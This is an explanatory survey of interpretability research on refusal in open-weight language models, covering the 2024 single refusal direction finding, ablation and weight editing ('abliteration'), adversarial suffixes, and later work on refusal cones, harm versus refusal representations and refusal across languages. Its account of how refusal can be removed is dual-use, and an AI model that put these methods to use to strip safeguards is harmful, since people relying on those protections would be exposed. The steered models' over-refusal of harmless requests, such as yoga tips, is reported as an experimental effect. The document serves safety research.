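# Interpretability Research and the Removal of Refusal from Open-Weight Language Models

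## Open weights, refusal training and activations

Refusal, in a language model, is the trained habit of declining requests that the model treats as harmful. A mainstream chatbot that is asked for bomb-making instructions, for example, will usually apologize and may offer something safer. Developers add this habit late in training, but when they publish a model for download, other people can remove it. One way of removing it grew out of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works. In 2024 researchers reported that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity, and public tools for removing refusal from released models, based on the finding, soon followed.

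### Hosted and downloaded models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. NPR's reporters compare weights to the knobs and dials of a machine in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The trained weights are a file of numbers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger model at 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

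Companies choose how much access to give to their models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, training data and code are all public. Most models that people call "open source" are more accurately called open-weight, because the developer publishes the weights but keeps the data and training code private. The point on the scale that matters for refusal is where anyone can download the weights.

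Below that point the model is hosted. The user sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, but has no access to the weights. The developer can therefore add safeguards outside the model. Filters can screen inputs and outputs, and staff can watch for patterns of abuse, check who their customers are and close accounts. The developer can also change or withdraw the model itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one.

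The developer loses these controls once someone downloads the model. It can ship a filter alongside the weights, but the filter is separate software and the user decides whether to run it. Casper and colleagues call such tools "trivial" to disable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can also no longer monitor use, detect abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Releasing the weights is irreversible, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. OpenAI acknowledges in the documentation for its open-weight models that it cannot revoke access once a determined attacker starts working on them.

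Open-weight models can still have some barriers to misuse beyond their training. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that a third-party company can run a model for users, and that company could apply its own filters. Websites that distribute models can delete a listing, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, though copies already downloaded remain usable. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware and some expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But the only protections a developer can count on to accompany released weights are those trained into them.

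### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train language models in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns language and facts from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, along with any dangerous material the text contains. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably refuse requests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse.

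*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to handle safety-related requests. Every such request belongs to a category with a written policy. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples. To make the examples, the researchers show a model each request together with the policy, record its reasoning and answer, and discard the examples whose answers a second model judges unsafe. They then train on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to follow the policy without being shown it and the behavior is stored in the weights. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

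In OpenAI's earlier models the score depended on whether the model had correctly complied or correctly refused. Yuan and colleagues found this brittle. They put two requests for exactly the same technical information to o3, a model trained that way. One sounded neutral and the other sounded malicious. The model answered the neutral one in full and refused the other. Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question:

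$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here *r* is the reward, *s* measures how well the answer keeps to the policy on a scale from 0 to 1, and *h* measures helpfulness on the same scale. To use invented values, a detailed and dangerous answer might have *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, and a refusal with an explanation and a safe alternative might get 0.6. Training pushes the model toward the last of these. *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites several efforts by other groups to replace bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Outright refusal remains the intended response to plainly harmful requests.

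Neither version deletes knowledge, so a model trained to refuse questions about a pathogen may still hold in its weights everything it learned about that pathogen. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them that further fine-tuning can remove.

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They skipped the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, so the experiment mostly tested what the models knew rather than how they had been trained to respond. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material through further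 training. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pre-training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

Filtering training data also has limits as a safeguard. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Casper and colleagues read the research as showing that filtering gives durable protection when it removes a whole domain of science, but not when it targets a simple tendency such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. A developer can combine filtering with refusal training. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data for its gpt-oss models and also trained them to refuse, although Casper and colleagues cite a test in which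 that filtering proved ineffective. The two methods protect against different things, and only refusal could in principle be switched off while leaving the model's knowledge intact.

### Activations, layers and directions

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, change from one text to the next. The model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and each layer in turn computes adjustments from that list and adds them to it. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and each running list has 2,880 entries. After the last layer, the list determines which token the model is likely to produce next.

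Single entries tend to respond to several unrelated things rather than to one concept such as "French" or "medicine", as the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains. Researchers have had more success matching concepts to combinations of entries. If a list of numbers is a point in space, a fixed combination of entries is a direction in that space, and the proposal that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. An early hint came from word vectors, where the difference between male and female terms behaves like a direction for gender. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts that subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king".

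Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, and researchers had found that the direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8) tracks whether a text is in French. This direction has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Now take a text whose activations are *a* = (4, 2). To find how far *a* points along *d*, multiply the matching entries and add:

$$a \cdot d = 4 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 4$$

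That 4 is the component of *a* along *d*. Another text with activations (3, −1) has a component of 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so on this measure it is much less French. Calculating the component requires both entries. According to the hypothesis as stated in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the component should rise or fall steadily with how strongly the text has the property.

The vector is also the sum of two parts, one along *d* and one perpendicular to it. The part along *d* is 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), which leaves (1.6, −1.2) as the perpendicular part. In the toy model, (1.6, −1.2) represents the same text with its Frenchness removed and everything perpendicular to Frenchness unchanged.

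Real models appear to represent far more concepts than their activation vectors have entries. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarizes the leading explanation, which is that the directions for these concepts overlap instead of all being at right angles. To see the effect of overlap in the toy model, suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for formal tone. The original vector (4, 2) has a component of 4 along it, but the remainder after removing French, (1.6, −1.2), has a component of only 1.6. Removing the French has also removed most of the formality, because the two directions overlap. Removing a direction from a real model can have the same kind of side effect.

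The hypothesis is also easy to overstate. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of claims that differ over which representations count as the same, so evidence for one claim may not support the others. In addition, a component can track a concept even if the model doesn't use that component. To show that a behavior depends on a direction, researchers have to intervene by changing the component, running the model again and checking whether the behavior changes. An intervention that removes a component is called ablation.

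### What interpretability research is for

Developers design the training process that produces a model's internal mechanisms, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that in almost all cases developers do not understand those mechanisms. According to their survey, a better understanding could let researchers monitor a model for internal signs of dangerous behavior that its output does not reveal, and predict how it will act in untested situations. Researchers could also extract knowledge from the model that people lack, and edit its mechanisms and parameters to suit human needs.

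The survey distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based work. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and try to determine what each piece does. In concept-based work, they start from a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal, and look for a piece of the network that corresponds to it.

So far the benefits of interpretability research are mostly prospective. Bengio and colleagues report that interpretability methods have seen little use in production systems, that they are not known to match other ways of evaluating a model, and that experts disagree considerably about their promise. Some of the research depends on open-weight models because it needs direct access to parameters and activations, which a chat window or programming interface does not give. Tse and colleagues count this access among the benefits of releasing weights. It allows outside researchers to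 study a safeguard, but it also allows others to tamper with it.

### Prompts, retraining and edited weights

People who want an answer that a model is trained to withhold have several routes, and they differ in what they change.

A prompt attack, or jailbreak, changes only the input. The user disguises the request or breaks it into innocent-looking pieces so that the model doesn't recognize it as something to refuse. This works on both hosted and downloaded models, and Bengio and colleagues mention one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading systems. Because the weights don't change, the model still refuses when the request is stated plainly. The developer of a hosted model can also train against the attack or filter it out once it becomes known.

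Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. To remove refusal, someone trains the model on examples in which it complies until it imitates them. This takes data and computing power, but no knowledge of how refusal works inside the model. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their hosted models, but they run the training themselves and can inspect the examples.

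A direct weight edit requires no training. Someone works out which change to the weights would produce the wanted behavior and makes it. Removing refusal this way is popularly called abliteration. The edit requires access to the weights, so an outside user cannot make it on a hosted model. Unlike fine-tuning, it also requires knowing where in the model the behavior resides. Whoever runs a model can also alter its activations as it runs, without changing the stored weights, and researchers often do this to test an idea before anyone edits a weight. Like fine-tuning, a weight edit is permanent and easy to copy, so one person can make it and many others can download the altered model, needing only to know how to run it.

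Concept-based interpretability tries to find where a behavior resides in a model. Its practitioners hope that people who want safer models will use the findings, for example to edit parameters. But the published results are also available to people who have a copy of the weights and want to remove the refusals, so a finding that explains a safeguard might also make it easier to remove.

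## The 2024 experiments on a refusal direction

The claim that refusal depends largely on one direction comes from experiments that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, they found a direction whose removal sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The paper came out in June 2024 and appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, later that year.

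### Precursors from 2023

Researchers had been finding and changing concept directions for some time. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argued for studying models through patterns spread across many units instead of through single neurons and the connections between them. In one experiment, they examined whether jailbreaks work because a disguised request no longer registers as harmful inside the model, or whether it still registers as harmful and the model answers anyway.

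To find out which, they compared the activations of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, on harmful and harmless instructions, and found a direction they could use to sort new instructions into the two groups with over 90% accuracy. Then they added jailbreaks to the instructions. One jailbreak got past the model's refusals about half the time and another nearly always, but sorting by the direction was still over 90% accurate. The model therefore complied for some reason other than a failure to register the harm.

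Zou and colleagues also tried strengthening the harmfulness direction. Under the more effective jailbreak, this raised the share of harmful instructions that the model refused from 16% to 81%. But when there was no jailbreak, the share of harmless instructions that the model followed fell from 94% to 86%. Adjusting the activations according to how strongly the model already represented the instruction as harmful made this drop slightly smaller.

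Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, looked for a direction tied to refusal in the 2023 post *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*. Red teaming means looking for a system's failures by provoking them. She collected questions with two answers each, one declining and one complying, and used the difference between them to compute a "refusal" vector for Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. She then subtracted the vector while the model was running.

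The altered model became less guarded, though not very coherent. It offered opinions on political parties and described stereotypes that it usually declined to discuss. When Panickssery asked whether it wanted to take over the world, it said yes and added "ahoy". She proposed the method as a safety check. If a small change to a model's activations can bring out an unwanted behavior, users might also bring it out with the right prompt, and a model that withstands such changes might deserve more confidence. A commenter asked how to calibrate the test, since nobody knew how much adversarial prompting a change of a given size corresponded to.

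Neither project had shown that removing one direction would reliably stop a model from refusing. Zou and colleagues had not reported using their harmfulness direction to do so. In related work from 2023, Panickssery and her co-authors found that steering a model toward or away from refusal could change its choice between two written answers, but did not work well when the model wrote freely.

### From a circuit to a direction

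Panickssery supervised an early stage of Arditi and Obeso's work on refusal and became a co-author of the 2024 paper. The team published a preview in April 2024 under nearly the same title, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. According to the preview, they first used reverse engineering to look for the "refusal circuit", the particular neurons and other components that work together to produce a refusal. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it.

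They suggested in a footnote that this might be because fine-tuning mostly adjusts mechanisms the model already has, so there might be no separate refusal circuit to find.

They turned instead to the concept-based approach. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate signal, which sets off the refusal, much as fire detectors in every room might be wired to one bell. If so, erasing the signal should stop refusals of all these requests, and injecting it should make the model refuse even harmless ones.

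### Finding the direction

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their developers had used different methods to train them to refuse. This variety made it less likely that the result came from a quirk of one company's training.

For each model, the researchers recorded activations on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. Individual requests also differ in topic, length and style, but averaging over many requests should largely cancel out those differences, leaving what the harmful requests have in common and the harmless ones lack.

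The two-number toy model from the previous section can show the calculation. Suppose the average activations are (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives a direction of length 1:

$$(5, 5) - (2, 1) = (3, 4), \qquad \frac{(3, 4)}{5} = (0.6, 0.8)$$

From here on, *d* stands for the refusal direction instead of the French direction. The harmful average has a component of 7 along *d*, and the harmless average has one of 2.

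In the preview, the researchers checked whether a single direction was a reasonable summary. They used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of points varies most. Past a certain depth in the model, that direction alone was enough to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it matched the difference between the averages of the two groups.

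At this stage the researchers knew only that the direction correlated with refusal. They had compared two kinds of request, one that the models refused and one that they answered, so the direction might reflect the harm in the request, the coming refusal, or some other difference between the two sets. To find out whether refusal depended on the direction, they had to intervene on it.

### Removing and adding the direction

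The first intervention tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal. The researchers ablated the direction while each model processed 100 harmful requests they had not used to find it. In the toy model, ablation moves a harmful request from (4, 2) to (1.6, −1.2), as in the French example, and the model keeps most of its information about what the user wants.

Without the intervention, the models refused nearly all of these requests. With the direction ablated, refusals fell sharply in every model family and at every size, and a separate classifier judged many of the answers unsafe. In one example, which the team described as cherry-picked, Gemma 7B wrote a phishing email.

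The second intervention tests whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal of a harmless request. The researchers added the difference between the averages to the activations for 100 harmless requests. In the toy model, a harmless request at (3, −1) has a component of 1 along the direction. Adding (3, 4) moves it to (6, 3), where its component is 6, close to the harmful average of 7.

The models then refused requests that they would normally answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for three benefits of yoga for physical health, and the altered model declines on the grounds that the information could be harmful. In the preview, Gemma 7B similarly would not list five books about machine learning, because machine learning "can be used for malicious purposes", and it warned that making education more like a game could be addictive. The reasons given were specific to the topic, so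 the added direction did more than insert a stock apology.

The team thought the second result unsurprising given earlier work. Zou and colleagues, for example, had found that strengthening their harmfulness direction made a model follow fewer harmless instructions. The second result still supports the first, because in the preview experiments the researchers had chosen each model's direction only for how well removing it stopped refusals, which did not guarantee that adding it would cause them.

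Each test partly makes up for a weakness in the other. Ablation might stop refusals by damaging something that refusal happens to rely on, much as cutting a building's power would silence its fire alarm, but such damage would not explain why adding the direction produces refusals. Adding the direction might cause refusals through a mechanism the model does not normally use, though this is less likely given that ablating the direction also stops ordinary refusals. Together, the tests are good evidence that the direction plays a causal role in these models' refusals.

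The experiments are weaker evidence that the refusal direction is the only one with this role, or that it has no other role. Two directions might each trigger a refusal. A direction can also overlap with unrelated concepts, as French overlapped with formality in the toy model, and removing it would then affect those concepts too.

The researchers also made the removal permanent by editing the stored weights, and reported minimal effect on the models' other capabilities. They did not think publishing the method introduced new risk, because people could already remove refusal cheaply by fine-tuning.

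### Adversarial suffixes

Arditi and colleagues then used the direction to study a jailbreak called an adversarial suffix. This is a string of seemingly meaningless text that makes a model answer a harmful request when added to the end of the request. Attackers find these strings by automated search, and why they work is not obvious from reading them.

The researchers found an adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the 13 models. They took harmful requests that the model normally refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix was a control, in case any extra text would have the same effect.

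The component along the refusal direction was high for the plain requests and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to roughly the level of harmless requests. The researchers traced part of the drop to attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one token to another. When the adversarial suffix was present, the heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction drew less on the request and more on the suffix. The suffix seems to have diverted these heads from the text that would have triggered a refusal.

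This result looks different from what Zou and colleagues had found a year earlier. Their harmfulness direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions when an adversarial suffix was attached, whereas a suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. One explanation is that the harmfulness direction marks harmful content while the refusal direction triggers refusal, and that a suffix can suppress the second without removing the first. The comparison is loose, though, because the two teams used different models, suffixes and methods of extracting a direction.

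The suffix analysis is also much narrower than the main experiments. It covers one model and one suffix, and Arditi and colleagues say it does not fully explain how such suffixes work. Another suffix might leave the refusal direction unchanged and interfere at a later stage. The component falls when the suffix succeeds, but the measurements alone do not prove that the fall causes the success. A direct test would restore the component with the suffix still in place and check whether the model refuses again.

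### Scoring refusals and harmful answers

In the two main tests, 13 models each answered 200 requests with and without the intervention, producing 5,200 answers. The researchers scored these automatically. For the refusal score, they checked each answer against a list of phrases common in refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI assistant", and counted it as a refusal if it contained at least one of them.

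The researchers also scored the answers to harmful requests for safety. Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify text, read each request with its answer and labelled the answer safe or unsafe. This score can differ from the one based on refusal phrases. A model asked for help with a fraud might instead explain how fraud victims can recover their money, which is harmless but contains no refusal phrase. It might also open with "I'm sorry to hear that", which matches a refusal phrase, and then help with the fraud. To support the claim that ablation makes a model comply with harmful requests, the model must both stop using refusal phrases and give unsafe answers.

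The 100 harmful requests came from *JailbreakBench*, a public test set by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) that covers ten categories of misuse, including fraud, malware, harassment and physical harm. Chao and colleagues also measured how well automatic judges recognize a harmful answer. Three experts labelled 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the researchers added 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. A phrase-matching judge, which counted any answer without refusal phrases as a successful attack, matched the human labels only 56.0% of the time and wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless cases. Llama Guard 2 matched the labels 87.7% of the time and wrongly flagged 13.2% of the harmless cases.

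That test measured how well phrase matching spots harmful answers, but the 2024 experiments used it to detect refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) later tested it on refusals directly, using 200 responses from 32 models. Human labellers found 94 refusals. Phrase matching missed 41 of them, mostly because the model had declined in indirect language. Of the responses it flagged as refusals, 93.0% were correct. These figures imply that phrase matching would put the sample's refusal rate at 28.5%, when the true rate was 47%.

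| Source | What the judge had to recognize | Phrase matching: agreement with people | Alternative judge: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Harmful answers | 56.0% | 87.7% (Llama Guard 2) |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | Refusals | 77.5% | 90.0% (a model fine-tuned as a judge) |

In the ablation test, missed refusals would make the intervention look more effective than it was, because a model that had started refusing in unusual words would be counted as complying. The safety score provides a check on this, since Llama Guard 2 should label an indirect refusal safe. In the addition test, missed refusals would make the intervention look less effective than it was. False alarms are the greater concern there because they would exaggerate the effect, but phrase matching produced few of them in the 2026 sample. The overall pattern in Arditi and colleagues' results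 is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Neither score measures whether an answer would help anyone do harm. Llama Guard 2 can label an answer unsafe because of its subject and apparent intent, even if the instructions are vague or wrong. The experiments do show that the models stopped refusing and produced the kind of text they had been trained to withhold.

### Limits of the findings

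Arditi and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for untested models, especially larger, proprietary or future ones. They tested thirteen models, a broad sample for this kind of work, but all date from 2024 or earlier. The preview adds that developers may change how they train models to refuse. OpenAI later made such a change, moving from rewarding plain refusals to rewarding safe and helpful answers. A model that gives a partial, safe reply to a dangerous question may not have a single signal that separates refusing from complying, and checking its replies against a list of apologetic phrases would be a poor way to measure its behavior.

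The method for finding the direction was also simple, and the researchers doubt that it was the best available. They present the paper as proof that such a direction exists, and leave it to others to work out how best to extract it. They say in the preview that they do not fully understand how a model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how the direction then leads to a refusal.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for convenience and say that it may stand for "harm", "danger", or something people have no word for. The tests cannot settle this because, if a model refuses whenever it represents a request as dangerous, removing a direction for danger would stop refusals and adding it would cause them, just as with a direction for refusal. The yoga example fits either reading, because the model both refused and described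 the topic as harmful.

An experiment by Zou and colleagues shows that a direction can control a behavior without being the model's representation of that behavior. They extracted directions for several emotions from Llama-2-Chat-13B and added them while the model handled harmful instructions. Adding sadness left the compliance rate at 0%, while adding happiness raised it to 100%. Few people would conclude from this that the happiness direction represents refusal.

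Arditi and colleagues also took the direction from a chat model and measured it in the corresponding base model. It was already stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, even though base models do not reliably refuse. This suggests that safety training connects refusal to a distinction the model has already learned, rather than creating the direction from nothing. It also gives some support to the view that the direction is related to harm, at least before safety training.

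Researchers have since tried to distinguish these possibilities. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarizes two revisions from 2025: Wollschläger and colleagues found many directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

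## Later experiments on how refusal is represented

Arditi and colleagues left open whether the direction they found is the only one that controls refusal, and whether it captures a model's whole representation of refusal. Researchers studied both questions in 2025 and 2026. Their results make the account of refusal more complicated but mostly do not contradict the original experiments.

### Cones of refusal directions

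In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked whether refusal depends on a single direction or a more complex shape. They studied models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, using an automated search to find directions rather than comparing average activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without disturbing the answers to harmless ones.

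They then looked for whole families of such directions. Each family starts from a few directions at right angles to one another and includes every mixture of them that uses no negative amounts:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

A cone contains every mixture of its starting directions, except that negative amounts are excluded because they could work against refusal. With two starting directions, the cone is a wedge covering a quarter of a plane, and with three it is a solid corner. To check a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, possibly because their activation lists are longer (5,120 entries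 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model).

Five directions at right angles need not be five separate mechanisms, because removing one can weaken another in later layers. In the toy model, a second direction *e* = (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to *d* = (0.6, 0.8). A text at (4, 2) has a component of 4 along *d* and 2 along *e*. Removing the part along *e* leaves (2.4, 3.2), and the component along *d* is still 4. But a real model has many layers, and each computes its adjustments from the whole list. If the next layer increased the component along *d* by the amount of the component along *e*, the component along *d* would normally rise to 6. With *e* ablated, it would stay at 4.

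This also happened in the real models. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the one calculated from averages, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the other just as strongly expressed at every layer. Searching with this requirement, they still found several directions that affected refusal, each weaker than the one before. In the smallest Gemma model, their effects added up, which would be surprising if the directions were all versions of one mechanism.

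A search like this might also find directions that can control a model but play no part in its ordinary operation. As a partial check, the researchers looked for input text that would lower the component along one of the independent directions. They found some, and with it the model answered harmful requests 36% of the time. They also caution that they optimized every direction toward the same example answers, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

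### Recognizing harm and refusing

All the directions in a cone affect the same behavior. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations just after the fixed markers that close the user's turn.

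The most informative cases were the models' mistakes, when they answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the request, the activations for a mistake mostly resembled those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. After the closing markers, they resembled those for other requests with the same outcome, an answer or a refusal. The models seemed to represent harm at the first point and refusal at the second.

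To measure the first of these, the researchers gave each request a score:

$$\Delta = \text{average over layers of } \left[\cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})\right]$$

Here *h* is the activation at the end of the request, and each *μ* is the average activation for either harmful or harmless requests. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score means the request's activation is more similar to the harmful average than to the harmless one. Zhao and colleagues call this score the model's "belief" about harm, though it measures similarity between activations.

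The table gives the percentage of mistakes for which the score still matched the true nature of the request.

| Type of mistake | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a plainly worded harmful request | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Answered a harmful request with an adversarial suffix | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Answered a harmful request reworded to be persuasive | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
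| Refused a harmless request | 100.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |

A model can evidently represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, but this does not explain every failure to refuse. For plainly worded requests, the pattern is strong in Llama 2 but close to chance in Qwen2. Persuasive rewording sometimes seems to change the representation of harm. The results for suffixes fit the earlier suggestion that a suffix can suppress refusal while leaving the representation of harm in place.

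Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the models' activations, called steering, could make them refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the directions' effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

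This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. A refusal might also begin with "No", so a direction that simply favored negative replies would give the same result.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of answering harmful requests. The models began to answer harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harmfulness score for those requests hardly changed. At least in this narrow test, fine-tuning changed how the models responded to harmful requests much more than how they represented them.

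### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request leaves out necessary information, calls for an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether these refusals work the same way as refusals of harmful requests. They sorted prompts from four public benchmarks into 11 categories and calculated a direction for each in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

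The directions for different categories differed considerably. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous were almost at right angles. Directions calculated from different samples of one category had similarities of about 0.95 or higher, so chance variation in the prompts does not explain the differences between categories.

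The researchers then steered the models along each direction and measured how often they refused harmful requests and harmless ones (over-refusal). Before steering, the models refused half of each group by design. Under strong steering, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones. These similar rates are little evidence by themselves that the directions have the same effect, because any differences would be hard to detect when the model refuses nearly everything.

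Moderate steering is a better test. At one such strength, the hate-speech direction made Gemma refuse every request in both groups, while the direction for incomplete requests produced 94% refusal and only 47% over-refusal. Much of this gap arises because some directions need stronger steering than others. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person gave 100% refusal and 66% over-refusal, and the hate-speech direction gave 98% and 65% at half that strength. Once the strength is adjusted, the two directions have almost the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

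The reason the model gave for refusing changed more. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the treats-it-as-a-person direction replied that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it did not understand. In Gemma, every refusal under the treats-it-as-a-person direction cited the model's own limits, but in Llama the most common reason under the corresponding direction was safety.

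The categories also cover different subjects, which might explain why their directions differ. Joad and colleagues tested this by rewriting prompts to invite another kind of refusal on the same topic, then recalculating the directions. Steering with the new directions shifted the stated reasons toward the new kind of refusal in four of six cases. In the clearest case, refusals citing the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The directions therefore seem to depend at least partly on the kind of refusal.

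To see why such different directions behave so similarly, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active for refused requests than for answered ones. Any two categories shared between 73% and 98% of their top 1,000 features. The researchers conclude that refusals have a common core, with more specialized features that affect the style. However, they report more features common to all 11 categories than to some pairs of categories, which is impossible, so the size of the core is uncertain.

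The core is also only part of the mechanism. Gemma had refused all the test requests before the researchers ablated a direction calculated from unsafe requests. Afterward, it refused at most 15% of the requests in each safety category, but still refused between 34% and 45% of those that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as a person.

### Refusal across languages

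Most of this work used English, so the direction might have been specific to refusals in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 other languages and tested models from four families. Ablating a direction calculated from English made the models comply with far more harmful requests in every language in which they normally refused. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance rates near or above 90%. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

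They called a language "safety-aligned" if the models refused reliably in it. Yoruba was the clear exception. Before any intervention, three of the models complied with between 57% and 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with less than 10% in English. Wang and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to how the models represent harm. In languages other than English, the models often separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly, so the refusal signal was weaker.

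Yoruba was also the only language in the study with clearly little text and few tools available for building language models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B. It complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. When a model already complies this often, ablation cannot raise the rate much. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining room each ablation used up:

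$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

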